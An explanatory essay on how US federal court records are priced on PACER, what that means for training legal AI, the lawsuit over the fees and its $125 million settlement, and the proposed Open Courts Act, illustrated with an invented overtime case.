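# Who Can Afford Legal Training Data, and What That Means for AI in Adjudication

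## What is in a court record, and which parts does a legal AI system learn from?

A court record consists of the documents that the parties to a lawsuit submitted, the evidence they attached, and the judge's rulings. The records of the United States federal courts are public, and anyone can read them online through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). The courts charge by the page for most of what the parties write, but the opinions in which judges explain their decisions are free.

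This pricing has long annoyed scholars and journalists. It now also matters to developers of legal AI, who build their programs from legal text. Legal AI means programs, most of them based on language models, that search case law, summarise and draft documents, or forecast how a case will end. Lawyers, members of the public and some judges use them. How well these programs work depends partly on which documents their developers could get.

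### One wage claim, 150 pages

An invented case illustrates the documents in a court record. A warehouse worker believes her employer owes her overtime pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal statute on minimum wages and overtime. She sues in a federal district court, which is a trial court. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, both sides submit written arguments, and the judge grants the company's request.

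| Document | Pages | Who writes it | Normally free or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket sheet | 12 | The court clerk's office, partly from entries that lawyers make when they file | Paid |
| Complaint | 25 | The worker's lawyer | Paid |
| Motion to dismiss | 8 | The company's lawyers | Paid |
| Supporting brief | 42 | The company's lawyers | Paid |
| Opposition | 28 | The worker's lawyer | Paid |
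| Reply | 15 | The company's lawyers | Paid |
| Opinion | 20 | The judge | Free |

The docket is the numbered, dated list of everything that anyone filed or the judge decided in the case. A reader who wants the company's brief has to find its entry there first. The docket contains hardly any argument, but it is the only document that shows the whole course of the case, including steps that nobody explained in writing.

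The complaint opens the lawsuit. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), it must give the grounds for the court's jurisdiction, a short and plain statement of the claim, and a demand for relief. Here the worker's lawyer writes that her shifts ran from eight to five, five days a week, with an unpaid hour for lunch, and that she "regularly" worked through lunch. Her scheduled hours total forty, so any lunch she worked through in a full week counts as overtime. By signing the complaint, the lawyer certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support or will probably have it after further investigation. The claims are usually unsworn, and no one has tested them at this stage.

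A motion is a request for a court order. The company's motion asks for dismissal on the ground that the complaint fails to state a claim on which a court could grant relief. The supporting brief contains the argument. At this stage the judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they add up to a "plausible" claim. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2007 and 2009 (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011, *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*). The company's lawyers argue that the worker never identifies a single week in which she worked more than forty hours. In the opposition, her lawyer answers that one missed lunch is enough and that the word "regularly" in the complaint covers it. In the reply, which is the final brief, the company argues that "regularly" is a conclusion and that the worker needed to allege a fact.

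All three documents are advocacy text, meaning that lawyers wrote them to persuade the court of one side's position. U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a brief as a statement of "one side's legal and factual arguments". The complaint and the motion are also partisan, though less openly. Together, the three documents make up 118 of the 150 pages.

Anything a party submits to the court is a filing. A judge's ruling is an order, and when the judge also explains the reasons in writing, the document is an opinion. The public can read opinions on PACER for free. *Facts About PACER and CM/ECF*, from the nonprofit Free Law Project, cites a 2004 judiciary memo that defines a written opinion as a document in which a judge "sets forth a reasoned explanation for a court's decision". An order that merely grants or denies a motion doesn't meet that definition, so PACER charges for it as it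 does for a brief. Courts also apply the label inconsistently, so readers sometimes pay for opinions that ought to be free.

No rule obliges the judge in the wage case to write those 20 pages. The federal rules let a judge rule on a motion to dismiss without stating findings or conclusions, and judges often do. *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* (Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker, 2007) recorded every judicial action in a thousand trial court cases from four jurisdictions and found that 3% of all orders were fully reasoned. Among orders that applied law to facts, where one would most expect reasons, the share was 17%. The count is nearly twenty years old, but *The Behavior of Federal Judges* also reports that district courts in general decide most matters without a written opinion. The wage case therefore has more written reasoning than most. If the judge had granted the motion in one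 line, the record might contain no free document at all.

### Where the papers are

Lawyers file documents in federal court through CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), and anyone with a PACER account can read the same documents through PACER. Lawyers need special access from the individual court to file, as U.S. Courts' *Electronic Filing (CM/ECF)* explains, and some courts also give this access to people who represent themselves. PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system holds more than a billion documents.

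The parties hardly notice the charge. When the company files its brief, the worker's lawyer gets an e-mail notice and can view the document once for free within 15 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *CM/ECF vs. PACER Access*. An outsider pays ten cents a page for the same brief, and a company or university assembling training data is nearly always an outsider.

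PACER is a federal service. Federal courts hear cases that turn on federal law, as the wage claim does, and some others, such as certain disputes between parties from different states. If the worker had sued in state court under her own state's wage law, her papers would be in that state's system, and the state would set the terms of access. Mississippi is an exception because its state courts also use PACER. Most civil litigation takes place in state courts, as *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Low-value, routine claims dominate there, many of them filed by companies that sue large numbers of people who have no lawyer.

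### How a model uses legal documents

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, developers have the model predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text and adjust its internal numbers after each attempt. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that most legal AI rests on models that began with general text, some of it legal, and became more specialised later. Some developers add a second round of pretraining on law alone. LEGALBERT, a small and by now old model, went through a million extra training steps on 3,446,187 court decisions from Harvard's digitised case law, according to *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025). From the wage case, such a collection could include only the judge's 20 pages. Developers of the Chinese legal model LuWen used a broader mix of 200 GB of text,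 a fifth of it legal. The legal part included court rulings, statutes, contracts, books and papers, according to *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026). The rest was general text, included so that the model would keep its general abilities.

Fine-tuning comes next and needs far fewer documents, which developers arrange as examples of a task done well. For example, the input could be the pages of the company's brief about the missing week, and the target output could be the heading the lawyers put above them: "The complaint identifies no week of more than forty hours." Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) built 23,332 pairs of this kind for *BriefMe*, to train and test models. They used only Supreme Court briefs because they wanted good legal writing that was free to obtain, and they note that many courts' dockets sit behind page charges or expensive subscriptions. A model trained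 on these pairs therefore learns from accomplished advocates arguing before the Supreme Court, but gets no examples of an ordinary employment lawyer defending an overtime complaint.

Retrieval does not change the model. When someone asks a question, a search program picks the documents in a store that seem closest to it and passes their text to the model with the question. Suppose the judge's law clerk asks whether courts have dismissed overtime complaints that name no particular week, and the store holds only opinions. A lawyer may have defeated this argument in a brief, with the judge denying the motion in one line. That brief would be the most useful document for the worker's side, but the search cannot find it. Search also misses documents that are in the store. Woo and colleagues removed case citations from passages in briefs and tested several methods of finding the missing case among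 24,525 candidates. The best method as of mid-2025 placed it in the first five results 31.5% of the time.

### What the judge has before deciding

Adjudication means deciding a dispute with binding effect. Judges, tribunals and arbitrators all do this. Arbitrators are neutral private decision-makers whose rulings bind the parties if they agreed to that beforehand. The dismissal of the wage claim is adjudication even though no witness testified, because under the federal rules a dismissal of this kind counts as a decision on the merits unless the judge's order states otherwise, and the worker cannot simply file the same claim again. A settlement is not adjudication, because the parties end the dispute themselves.

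Koenecke and colleagues separate a judge's tasks, such as finding and summarising legal material or drafting an opinion, from judgments, such as whether a defendant is liable. AI can be used for either. A program that summarises the 42-page brief performs a task, while one that recommends dismissal is taking part in the judgment. The two are harder to separate than they seem, because a summary of the opposition that leaves out the point about a single missed lunch may settle the case.

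Either way, the program has to work from filings, because the opinion does not exist yet when the judge sits down to decide. On that day, the record holds the docket, the complaint and 93 pages of motion papers.

The opinion is also a selective account of those papers. Judges write it looking backward and, as Woo and colleagues put it, frame the outcome as the natural conclusion from the law, whereas lawyers write briefs to bring about a decision that nobody has made yet. Suppose the worker's complaint spends four pages on a time clock that deducted the lunch hour from every shift, whether or not anyone took lunch. The judge's reasoning depends on the missing week, so the opinion gives the clock half a sentence. A model that learns from the opinion gets the facts as selected by a judge who already knew the outcome.

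For learning what the law is, opinions generally seem to be better training data than briefs, because a judge has weighed both sides, and the two sides' briefs cannot both be right about "regularly". But a program that helps a judge decide a case has only the parties' conflicting arguments to read, because no judge has weighed them yet.

The same problem has weakened research on judgment prediction, which tries to forecast how a court will decide. Lera and colleagues note that many studies gave their models the judgment itself or the facts as the court found them, neither of which any litigant had while the case was pending. Their own study used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 federal and state civil cases across 12 states. After each new document, their model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. To avoid giving the model the answer, they removed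 the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They tested the model on later cases than those it was trained on.

The model's forecasts were right 61% of the time. Always predicting a loss for the plaintiff would have been right 44% of the time, since plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases in the sample. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95 to 97% of the time. The strongest predictor was how the earlier cases with the most similar records had ended, a comparison that experienced litigators make from memory. Applying the method to the overtime dispute would therefore require the complaints and briefs from thousands of other lawsuits, as well as the worker's complaint and the company's brief.

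Lera and colleagues got their documents from commercial providers of court records. Anyone can download the judge's opinion, when there is one, for free. Which documents a legal AI system learns from may therefore depend on what its developers can afford.

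## What does it cost to buy federal court records in bulk?

PACER charges by the page and stops counting at 30. A document of *p* pages costs

*f* × min(*p*, 30)

where *f* is the fee per page and min(*p*, 30) is the smaller of the page count and 30. The fee is $0.10 until 31 December 2026. On 1 January 2027 it rises to $0.12 for five years, according to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026). In the wage case, the company's 42-page brief therefore costs $3.00 now and $3.60 from January. A 300-page exhibit would cost the same.

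The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, sets the fee. It introduced the cap in 2002 and extended it to docket sheets in 2003 (Free Law Project, 2017). It left out transcripts of hearings and trials because a cap would have put their price out of line with what people already paid for them. A 300-page trial transcript costs $30 now and will cost $36.

Searches have no cap either. Search results have no page breaks, so PACER counts every 4,320 bytes as one page, as it does for docket sheets. A search that finds nothing is billed as one page. Free Law Project (2016) points out that users learn the price of a search only after PACER has charged them for it. Writing for the same organisation, Reitman (2026) warns in *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away* that one research session can easily cost more than $100.

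Documents marked as opinions are free, and anyone can read court files for free at a public terminal in a courthouse, although printing them there costs ten cents a page. PACER also waives the bill of any user whose charges for the quarter are $30 or less, a limit that rises to $40 with the new fee.

### The wage case, once and 100,000 times

| Document | Pages | Pages charged | Price now | Price from January 2027 |
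|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docket sheet | 12 | 12 | $1.20 | $1.44 |
| Complaint | 25 | 25 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Motion to dismiss | 8 | 8 | $0.80 | $0.96 |
| Supporting brief | 42 | 30 | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Opposition | 28 | 28 | $2.80 | $3.36 |
| Reply | 15 | 15 | $1.50 | $1.80 |
| Opinion | 20 | 0 | free | free |
| Whole record | 150 | 118 | $11.80 | $14.16 |

The opinion's 20 pages are free and the cap exempts 12 pages of the brief, which leaves 118 billable pages. (The parties' own papers also total 118 pages, but only because the docket sheet is 12 pages long, the same number the cap exempts.) If the clerk forgot to mark the opinion as an opinion, the record would cost another $2.00 at today's rate.

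This is a small sum for one case, but 100,000 cases of the same size cost $1.18 million now and will cost about $1.42 million from January. A developer might well want that many, since Lera and colleagues used slightly more for their forecasting model.

These totals leave out the cost of finding the cases. A careful buyer can keep that cost low, because PACER doesn't charge for going straight to a case by its number. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, also offers a free database of federal cases, which PACER's *Fee Exemption Request for Researchers* recommends for working out what data a project needs. The database has information about the cases but none of their documents.

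The quarterly waiver hardly helps. PACER waives the $23.60 charge for two wage cases, but a third brings the total to $35.40, and the user owes the full amount once the total passes $30. The higher limit doesn't change this, because from January two cases will cost $28.32 and three will cost $42.48. At two cases a quarter, one person would need 12,500 years to collect 100,000 records for free. Colleagues can't easily multiply the allowance, because when an organisation puts its staff's accounts on one bill, the waiver applies only if the whole bill is under the limit, according to PACER's *Policy & Procedures*. The same policy prohibits collecting data "in a manner that avoids billing", which probably covers spreading a large purchase over many separate accounts.

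Buying fewer documents per case saves much more. The docket sheet and the complaint together cost $3.70, so 100,000 pairs would cost $370,000. Free Law Project worked with a start-up on a collection of dockets and initial complaints in labour cases from 2009 to 2017, including claims under the Fair Labor Standards Act. A model trained on such a collection would learn from workers' allegations, but not from employers' arguments about missing weeks or the workers' answers to them.

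### The price of everything

Lissner (2016), in *The Cost of PACER Data?*, estimated that buying all of PACER would cost about $910 million, which he rounded to one billion. Free Law Project, which Lissner runs, had counted the pages in a few million PACER documents and found an average of 9.1 per document, or $0.91 at ten cents a page. The judiciary put the number of documents at more than one billion. At twelve cents a page, the total would be $1.09 billion.

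The estimate is rough, as Lissner acknowledged. Ignoring the 30-page cap and counting free opinions as paid documents push it too high, while leaving out docket sheets and searches pushes it too low. The number of documents is also uncertain. *Declaration of Thomas Lee and Michael Lissner* (Lee and Lissner, 2017), an expert statement for a lawsuit over the fees, cites a 2015 journal article that puts it at "well over" 600 million. Using 600 million would lower the total to roughly $550 million, but parties file tens of millions of new documents every year. A range of $500 million to $1.5 billion seems safe.

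Smaller collections are expensive as well. In 2020 Free Law Project gathered $1.9 million worth of material from the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of Illinois, one of 90 bankruptcy courts. At ten cents a page, that is 19 million charged pages. For every case from 2007 to 2017, it downloaded only the docket sheet, the petition that opened the case, and the docket entries containing the word "final".

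A single case can also be expensive, because the cap applies to each document and not to the whole case. Free Law Project's *Downloading Important Cases on PACER Costs More than a Brand New Car* (2016) put the price of one very large bankruptcy at no less than $20,800. Large bankruptcies and mass-injury lawsuits involve thousands of people, but anyone building a collection on a fixed budget has a reason to skip them.

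### Downloading by program

A set of 100,000 wage cases contains 600,000 paid documents, too many to buy by hand. PACER's policy, as posted in 2024, does not forbid using a program to download documents and pay for them. It does forbid avoiding the fees, and violators risk criminal prosecution or a civil suit. The policy also treats it as misuse to repeatedly run an automated process over the free parts of PACER, such as the court calendar and the basic details at the head of a case, to collect case information. It is unclear whether this rule also covers a program that collects thousands of free opinions, so a cautious developer would ask first.

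The courts can also slow down or suspend an account that causes congestion. A 2021 notice, which PACER still listed in May 2026, reminds users to limit large data pulls to off-peak hours. This suggests that the judiciary does not object to large downloads as such.

Lawyers who file documents face a stricter rule. PACER's *Are there any limits to electronic filing privileges?* prohibits extracting data from CM/ECF, the filing system, with any program that the court did not provide. A law firm therefore can't use its filing login as a free source of training data, but a company with an ordinary account can run a script, preferably at night, if it can pay the $1.18 million.

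### Research exemptions

Some academics can avoid the fee. The Judicial Conference's *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* lets courts exempt certain users, including individual researchers at educational institutions, people too poor to pay, lawyers working for free, and nonprofits. Under the schedule, exemptions should be the exception, and courts should not grant them to journalists, government agencies or privately paid lawyers. Researchers must show that the fee would be an unreasonable burden, that their project is scholarly and limited in scope, and that they don't intend to put the data on the internet or use it commercially.

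PACER's *Application for Multi-Court Exemption* (2025) requires researchers to state their hypothesis, the number and type of documents, the courts and the period, and whether they will search by hand or run a script. They may not ask for an indefinite period. Scripts are evidently acceptable, but an application for "every employment case, to train a language model" would have trouble meeting the requirement that requests be narrowly tailored to a defined project.

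Courts do grant fee exemptions for work on AI. In September 2025 the chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina exempted Stefan Savage, a professor studying how generative AI affects the integrity of legal documents. The order, *Application for Exemption from the Electronic Public Access Fees* (2025), covers only Savage's use of that court's files for that project, for one year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana issued its own order, *In Re Exemption from Electronic Public Access Fees for Professor Stefan Savage* (2025), which runs from 19 August 2025 to 19 December 2026. A researcher who wants national coverage may therefore have to track dozens of exemptions with different expiry dates.

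Both orders also prohibit Savage from transferring the data to anyone else, including through online databases. This restriction dates from September 2006, when the PACER Service Center explained that researchers may quote exempted documents in scholarly work but may not share the documents themselves unless the court expressly allows it. The restriction matters in machine learning because researchers usually publish their datasets so that others can check their results and train better models. Woo and colleagues could not have released their collection of briefs without a court's permission if it had come from exempted PACER downloads.

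Under this rule, Free Law Project had to delete thousands of records it had downloaded for a researcher with a fee exemption, according to Above the Law's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents*. Nobody disputed that the researcher had obtained the documents legally. By Free Law Project's account, a senior official at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which runs PACER, once said privately that sharing data obtained under an exemption would undermine the fee schedule. The concern is easy to understand, since nobody would need to pay for a court's files again if one exempted professor could post them online.

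Neither the fee schedule nor the application form mentions trained models. A researcher who trained a model on briefs obtained under the fee exemption and published the model would not be sharing the briefs themselves, although language models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. The form does ask whether the applicant plans to redistribute "the product" of the research, so a court would have a chance to object. This question doesn't arise for a company that sells legal software, because the exemption excludes commercial use.

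### Where the money goes

The judiciary collects about $147 million a year in PACER fees. Reitman, citing the judiciary's budget papers, gives $154.1 million for 2025 and an expected $142 million in both 2026 and 2027. The courts depend on this income because Congress appropriates nothing for PACER.

They also argue that the fee falls on those who can afford it. According to PACER, 75 percent of users pay nothing in a given quarter. In 2019 about 87 percent of the revenue came from 2 percent of users, whom the Omaha Daily Record's *Judiciary Doubles Waiver For Access to Court Records* describes as large financial institutions and companies that aggregate court data. The argument has some force for the public, since most people who look up one lawsuit will never get a bill. But it doesn't help a small developer, because a start-up that buys 100,000 wage cases pays the same rate as a bank and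 would presumably be among the 2 percent. The Justice Department also pays about $5 million a year, according to the magazine Reason.

The judiciary says it needs the 2027 increase to replace its ageing case management system, a project it expects to cost $700 million to $800 million over six years. Security concerns led it to speed up the work. Adding two cents to the ten-cent fee would bring in about $29 million a year if PACER use stayed the same, or about $147 million over the five years, which is about a fifth of the project's cost. The rest would have to come from the existing ten cents or from savings elsewhere.

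Critics compare the fees with the cost of storing and sending the documents. Lee and Lissner, experts for users suing over the fees, estimated that cost from Amazon's August 2017 cloud storage prices for government customers. They generously assumed two billion documents averaging 254 kilobytes. Storing them would cost $226,041.60 a year, and serving two billion page requests would add $800 for retrieval and $558.24 for data transfer. The total, $227,399.84, was 0.16 percent of PACER's fee income in 2016.

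Divided by those two billion requests, the total is about a hundredth of a cent per page. At that rate, the 100,000 wage cases would cost about $1,340.

Lee and Lissner conceded that PACER predates cheap cloud storage, that the courts might have to buy storage through a reseller at a higher price, and that outsiders couldn't foresee every expense. The last concession is large because their 2017 estimate leaves out the programmers who maintain PACER, the staff who answer its phones, and security. Reason puts the operating cost at about $3 million a year, more than ten times their estimate. Even if the true cost were fifty times their estimate, it would be about $11 million, or less than 8 percent of PACER's current revenue.

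The judiciary gives much higher figures. In 2019 a federal judge told Congress that PACER costs more than $100 million a year to operate, the legal news site Above the Law reported. In December 2020 the courts estimated that a bill for free access would cost $2 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $46 million over ten years, according to *Is Open Access Equal Access?*, a history of the fees.

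Much of the gap comes from what each side counts. U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Program* describes PACER as a portal to CM/ECF, and the fees pay for both. The courts would need CM/ECF even if no outsider read a document, because lawyers file documents in it and judges and clerks manage cases with it. If readers should pay for all of that, $147 million a year is not obviously too much, but if they should pay only for the copies they receive, the price is hundreds of times too high on Lee and Lissner's figures and perhaps fifty times too high on Reason's. The E-Government Act of 2002 allows the judiciary to charge for access "only to the extent necessary", and PACER users sued over what that phrase covers.

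## Are the fees lawful, and can a court or Congress end them?

The fees are lawful as long as the judiciary spends the money on public electronic access to federal court dockets. The courts decided this in a ten-year lawsuit, which the government settled for $125 million. No court has held that the records must be free. Congress could make them free, and a bill before the Senate would do so, but it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

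### What the statute allows

The power to charge comes from a note to section 1913 of title 28 of the United States Code. The note is ordinary law, but the Code's editors print it beneath the section instead of giving it its own number. Under the note, the Judicial Conference "may, only to the extent necessary, prescribe reasonable fees" for access to information held on computers. The Conference can charge some classes of users more than others, and it must provide for exemptions that avoid unreasonable burdens and promote public access. Under a second paragraph, the fees are "to reimburse expenses incurred in providing these services". The Conference must send Congress each new fee schedule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but it doesn't need Congress's approval.

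The words "only to the extent necessary" date from the E-Government Act of 2002. The Senate committee that handled the bill wanted the courts to move from user fees towards a system in which the information is "freely available to the greatest extent possible". It also noted that PACER's fee, then seven cents a page, was already more than it cost to send out the documents.

The PACER fee rose to eight cents a page in 2005 and ten cents in 2012, according to *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States of America* (2024), the opinion in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement. The courts' administrators justified the 2005 increase by saying that Congress expected PACER fees to fund CM/ECF, the filing system. By the end of 2006, the judiciary had collected $32.2 million more in fees than it had spent, and it responded by using the fees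 to pay for more programs. In 2009, Senator Joe Lieberman, who had sponsored the E-Government Act, complained that the fees were "well higher than" the cost of PACER. Yearly fee income still grew from $102.5 million in 2010 to $146.4 million in 2016.

The statute doesn't specify what the fees must be necessary for. The users who sued said the judiciary could recover only the marginal cost of operating PACER, meaning the extra cost of serving the documents people request. The government said it could charge whatever it thought necessary for providing information to the public by electronic means. The users' reading would have cut the price to a small fraction of a cent per page, based on Lee and Lissner's cost estimate. The government's reading would have allowed the fees to pay for almost any court computer system that sends information to someone.

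### The lawsuit

Three nonprofits sued in the federal district court in Washington on 21 April 2016: the National Veterans Legal Services Program (for which the case is named), the Alliance for Justice, and the National Consumer Law Center. They relied on the Little Tucker Act, which lets people bring money claims of up to $10,000 against the United States in a district court. They claimed an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government had collected more than the statute allowed and had to return the excess.

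The government replied that users should first have complained to the PACER Service Center. Judge Ellen Huvelle disagreed because PACER's complaint procedure was for billing errors and nobody was alleging one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States*. In January 2017 she allowed the nonprofits to sue on behalf of nearly everyone who had paid PACER fees since April 2010.

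On 31 March 2018 she rejected both sides' readings of the statute and examined whether each program the fees had supported helped the public access information on the courts' docketing system.

| What PACER fees paid for | Huvelle's ruling in 2018 |
|---|---|
| CM/ECF | Lawful |
| Electronic notices in bankruptcy cases | Lawful |
| Technology in courtrooms | Mostly unlawful |
| A web service for jurors | Unlawful |
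| A notification system under the Violent Crime Control Act | Unlawful |
| A study of offering Mississippi's state court documents through CM/ECF | Unlawful |

Both sides appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in Little Tucker Act cases. In August 2020 three judges unanimously upheld Huvelle's interpretation, which they said "got it just right". They thought the nonprofits had joined "only to the extent necessary" from the start of the note to the words about reimbursing expenses near the end, and paid little attention to the text between, which allows fees for access to information generally and doesn't mention PACER. Fed Circuit Blog explains that, in the judges' view, the 2002 amendment only changed a requirement to charge fees into permission to charge them.

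The judges also rejected the government's reading. They held that the fees can pay only for giving the public electronic access to information stored on a federal court docketing system. The fees can cover fixed costs too, so they aren't limited to the cost of sending one more page.

The nonprofits and their supporters also raised the public's First Amendment right of access to the courts. The judges accepted that excessive fees might infringe this right and treated that as a reason to read the statute narrowly, but they did not expect fees that merely covered the cost of electronic access to keep many people out. A future challenger could still argue that a particular fee is unconstitutional, but the case would be hard to win because the judiciary could point to the quarterly waiver and the free terminals in courthouses. Those don't help someone who needs 100,000 complaints, but a court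 might well decide that the First Amendment protects the right to read the records, not to buy them in bulk at a low price.

The Federal Circuit did not decide whether the fees could pay for all of CM/ECF or only part of it. A good deal of CM/ECF arguably has little to do with public access. The government argued that all of the spending was lawful, and the nonprofits disagreed. Much of the money at stake depended on the answer, but the two sides settled before any court decided the question.

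### Who gets the $125 million

The class settled for roughly a quarter of the most it could have won, which was about $500 million. It had reason to be cautious, because the government argued that it owed nothing even after losing the appeal. The government said no one could prove that the fee would have been lower if the judiciary had not spent money on the unlawful programs. Judge Paul Friedman, who had taken over the case, considered this argument a serious obstacle for the class and approved the settlement on 20 March 2024.

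It covers people and organisations that paid PACER fees between 21 April 2010 and 31 May 2018, the date on which the judiciary stopped the unlawful spending. Federal agencies get nothing. Someone who paid *F* dollars in that period receives

min(*F*, 350) + *r* × max(*F* − 350, 0)

where *r* is the same fraction for everyone. A user who paid $100 gets all of it back, and a user who paid $1,000 gets $350 plus a fraction *r* of the other $650. Nobody has to file a claim, because the judiciary knows who paid what. Most class members will get a full refund.

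Large buyers will get back only a small part of what they paid. The judiciary collected more than $920 million in fees from fiscal 2010 to 2016 alone, so the class probably paid about a billion dollars over the whole period. There is $100 million to distribute, so *r* must be less than about a tenth. A developer that bought the 100,000 wage cases for $1.18 million in 2015, for example, would get back less than $120,000.

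The other $25 million covers the lawyers' fee of $23,863,345 (19.1 percent of the fund), the cost of running the case and the settlement, and $10,000 for each of the three nonprofits.

The administrator notified more than 500,000 account holders, and five people objected. One of them, Eric Isaacson, a lawyer with his own practice who had paid $3,823.50 in fees, appealed. He argued that the formula would give a windfall to big law firms, whose clients had probably reimbursed them long ago. Friedman had conceded that this point "makes some sense in the abstract" but found the firms' claims as valid as anyone else's. Isaacson also argued that some users would recover more than $10,000, which would put the case outside the Little Tucker Act.

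The Federal Circuit rejected his appeal on 20 March 2026, treating each download as a separate claim (opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States*). At ten cents a page, a single download would have to be longer than 100,000 pages to exceed the $10,000 limit. The court refused to rehear the case in June (Mealey's, *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing After Upholding PACER Class Settlement*, 2026).

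Only the Supreme Court could still disturb the settlement. The deadline to petition it, 90 days with a possible 60-day extension, has passed, but a petition filed in time could be pending. The case was not among the 20 at the top of Fed Circuit Blog's *Supreme Court Petitions* on 1 December 2026, but the full list has 692 entries, so it could appear further down.

### Why the price could still go up

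The suit was about fees the judiciary had already collected, and the settlement returns some of that money. It doesn't lower the price per page, create a way to download records in bulk, or change the ban on sharing exempted documents. Refunds go only to people who paid fees, so a researcher who gave up on a project in 2014 because the documents cost too much gets nothing. Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for more openness in the federal courts, calculated in *PACER settlement a milestone but not the endgame* (2022) that an ordinary PACER user would have paid $11 just to read the docket and the settlement papers.

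The courts decided which programs the fees can support but did not set a maximum fee, so the lawful fee depends on what those programs cost. Huvelle had ruled that the fees can pay for CM/ECF, so the judiciary can cite the cost of replacing it to justify the increase in January.

Someone could sue again and argue that the parts of the new system that only judges and clerks use are not public access. The Federal Circuit left this question open in 2020, and the argument seems respectable. But the last suit took ten years and the increase is supposed to last five, so even a successful suit would probably lead only to another round of refunds, which would again go to those who had been able to pay in the first place. Reitman observes that the per-page fee has never come down after an increase, which is a reason to doubt that this one will end on schedule.

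### The Open Courts Act

Congress can end the fees, though the courts would not. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *Open Courts Act of 2026* (S. 4667) on 2 June 2026. It would require the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to build one central records system for the federal courts, with a separate public site, within five years of enactment. The office could take a sixth year if it told Congress by the end of the fourth year that it needed the extra time. From the deadline, the whole system would be free to use.

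The new system would hold dockets, filings, orders, opinions and audio recordings from federal courts, except the Supreme Court and the special courts for surveillance and for removing suspected terrorists. The bill does not cover state courts, so the system would not include the routine debt and eviction cases that fill them.

Several provisions would suit AI developers very well, whether or not the drafters had them in mind:

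- The system must offer search, bulk access and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. This applies to the documents themselves and to the information about them.
- Documents must have permanent, predictable web addresses, and the system must not "unduly restrict automated tools" that access, index or archive them.
- The text must be searchable and, where practicable, in a widely accepted format that no company owns.
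- Every order and opinion must have a machine-readable citation made up of the year, the court and a serial number.

Under these rules, a developer could collect the wage worker's complaint, the company's brief and the judge's ruling with one script and link them reliably. Because of the word "unduly," the courts could still slow down a program that overloaded the site.

The bill would also require the courts to keep the files of a closed case online for 15 years or until they transferred them to the National Archives, whichever came later. Written opinions issued after the bill became law would stay online permanently. The briefs in an old case could therefore eventually drop off the site while the opinion remained, and anyone who wanted the briefs would need to have copied them earlier.

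### Five years of extra fees

Until the new system is ready, heavy users would pay more than they do now. Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the Judicial Conference would have to set "additional fees" for anyone, other than a government agency, who runs up $25,000 or more in access fees in a quarter or who uses bulk-access functions. The money would go towards building the new system.

At 12 cents a page, $25,000 buys about 208,000 pages. A full record of the wage case will cost $14.16, so the extra fees would start at the 1,766th case in a quarter. A developer who wanted 100,000 cases and stayed below the threshold would need 57 quarters, or more than 14 years. Waiting five or six years to get the records for free would make more sense.

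The bill leaves the amount of the extra fees to the Conference, which would set them after inviting public comment. They could be trivial or high enough to rule out large purchases. If the Conference tried to recover the cost of the new system from these users over five years, even the low end of the judiciary's estimate, $700 million, would require $140 million a year, nearly as much as all PACER users combined pay now. The bill would let the Conference try to raise that much but wouldn't require it to.

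The bulk-access condition has no minimum, and the bill exempts government agencies but not researchers or nonprofits. If the courts opened bulk downloads for part of the new system before the deadline, a graduate student who downloaded one small file could owe the fee. The Conference might exempt researchers and nonprofits in its schedule.

The interim fees would therefore work against the newcomers that free access is supposed to help. A company that already holds millions of filings could just add new ones to its collection, while a start-up would have to buy everything at the higher price, get its data from an established company, or postpone its product. The established companies' advantage would last five or six years, a long time in AI, and then shrink because anyone could download the same federal records.

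### Who would pay instead

The bill would fund free access by having federal agencies keep paying the judiciary what they now pay in PACER fees, adjusted for inflation. The Justice Department's share is only about $5 million a year. If the agencies' payments fell short, the Conference would have to raise filing fees, based on the type of claim, the sum demanded and the filer's means. People with an adjusted gross income below $250,000 would generally be exempt, so the warehouse worker would almost certainly pay nothing extra. If more than $50 million in uncommitted fee money remained at the end of a year, the surplus would go to the Treasury, which would prevent a repeat of 2006.

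The change would move the cost from people who read court records to people who start lawsuits. One argument for this is that litigants use the courts, but higher filing fees could discourage some lawsuits. The income exemption and the judges' power to waive the fee would protect most individuals, though the higher fees might still burden small companies.

The judiciary's main objection has been cost, and its $2 billion estimate for an earlier bill was far above the Congressional Budget Office's. In 2022 the budget office estimated that a modernised records system would save the government $343 million over ten years compared with keeping the old one, according to Fix the Court. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *federal judiciary* posts that one reason is that charging people is expensive, and a free site needs no payment system.

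The 2022 figure deserves some caution. At today's level, fees bring in nearly $1.5 billion over a decade, so a free system can save money only if other fees replace most of that income or the new software is far cheaper to run than the old. The estimate also predates the judiciary's current forecast of what the replacement will cost. But the judiciary plans to spend the money for the replacement whether or not Congress passes the bill, so most of it is not a cost of free access.

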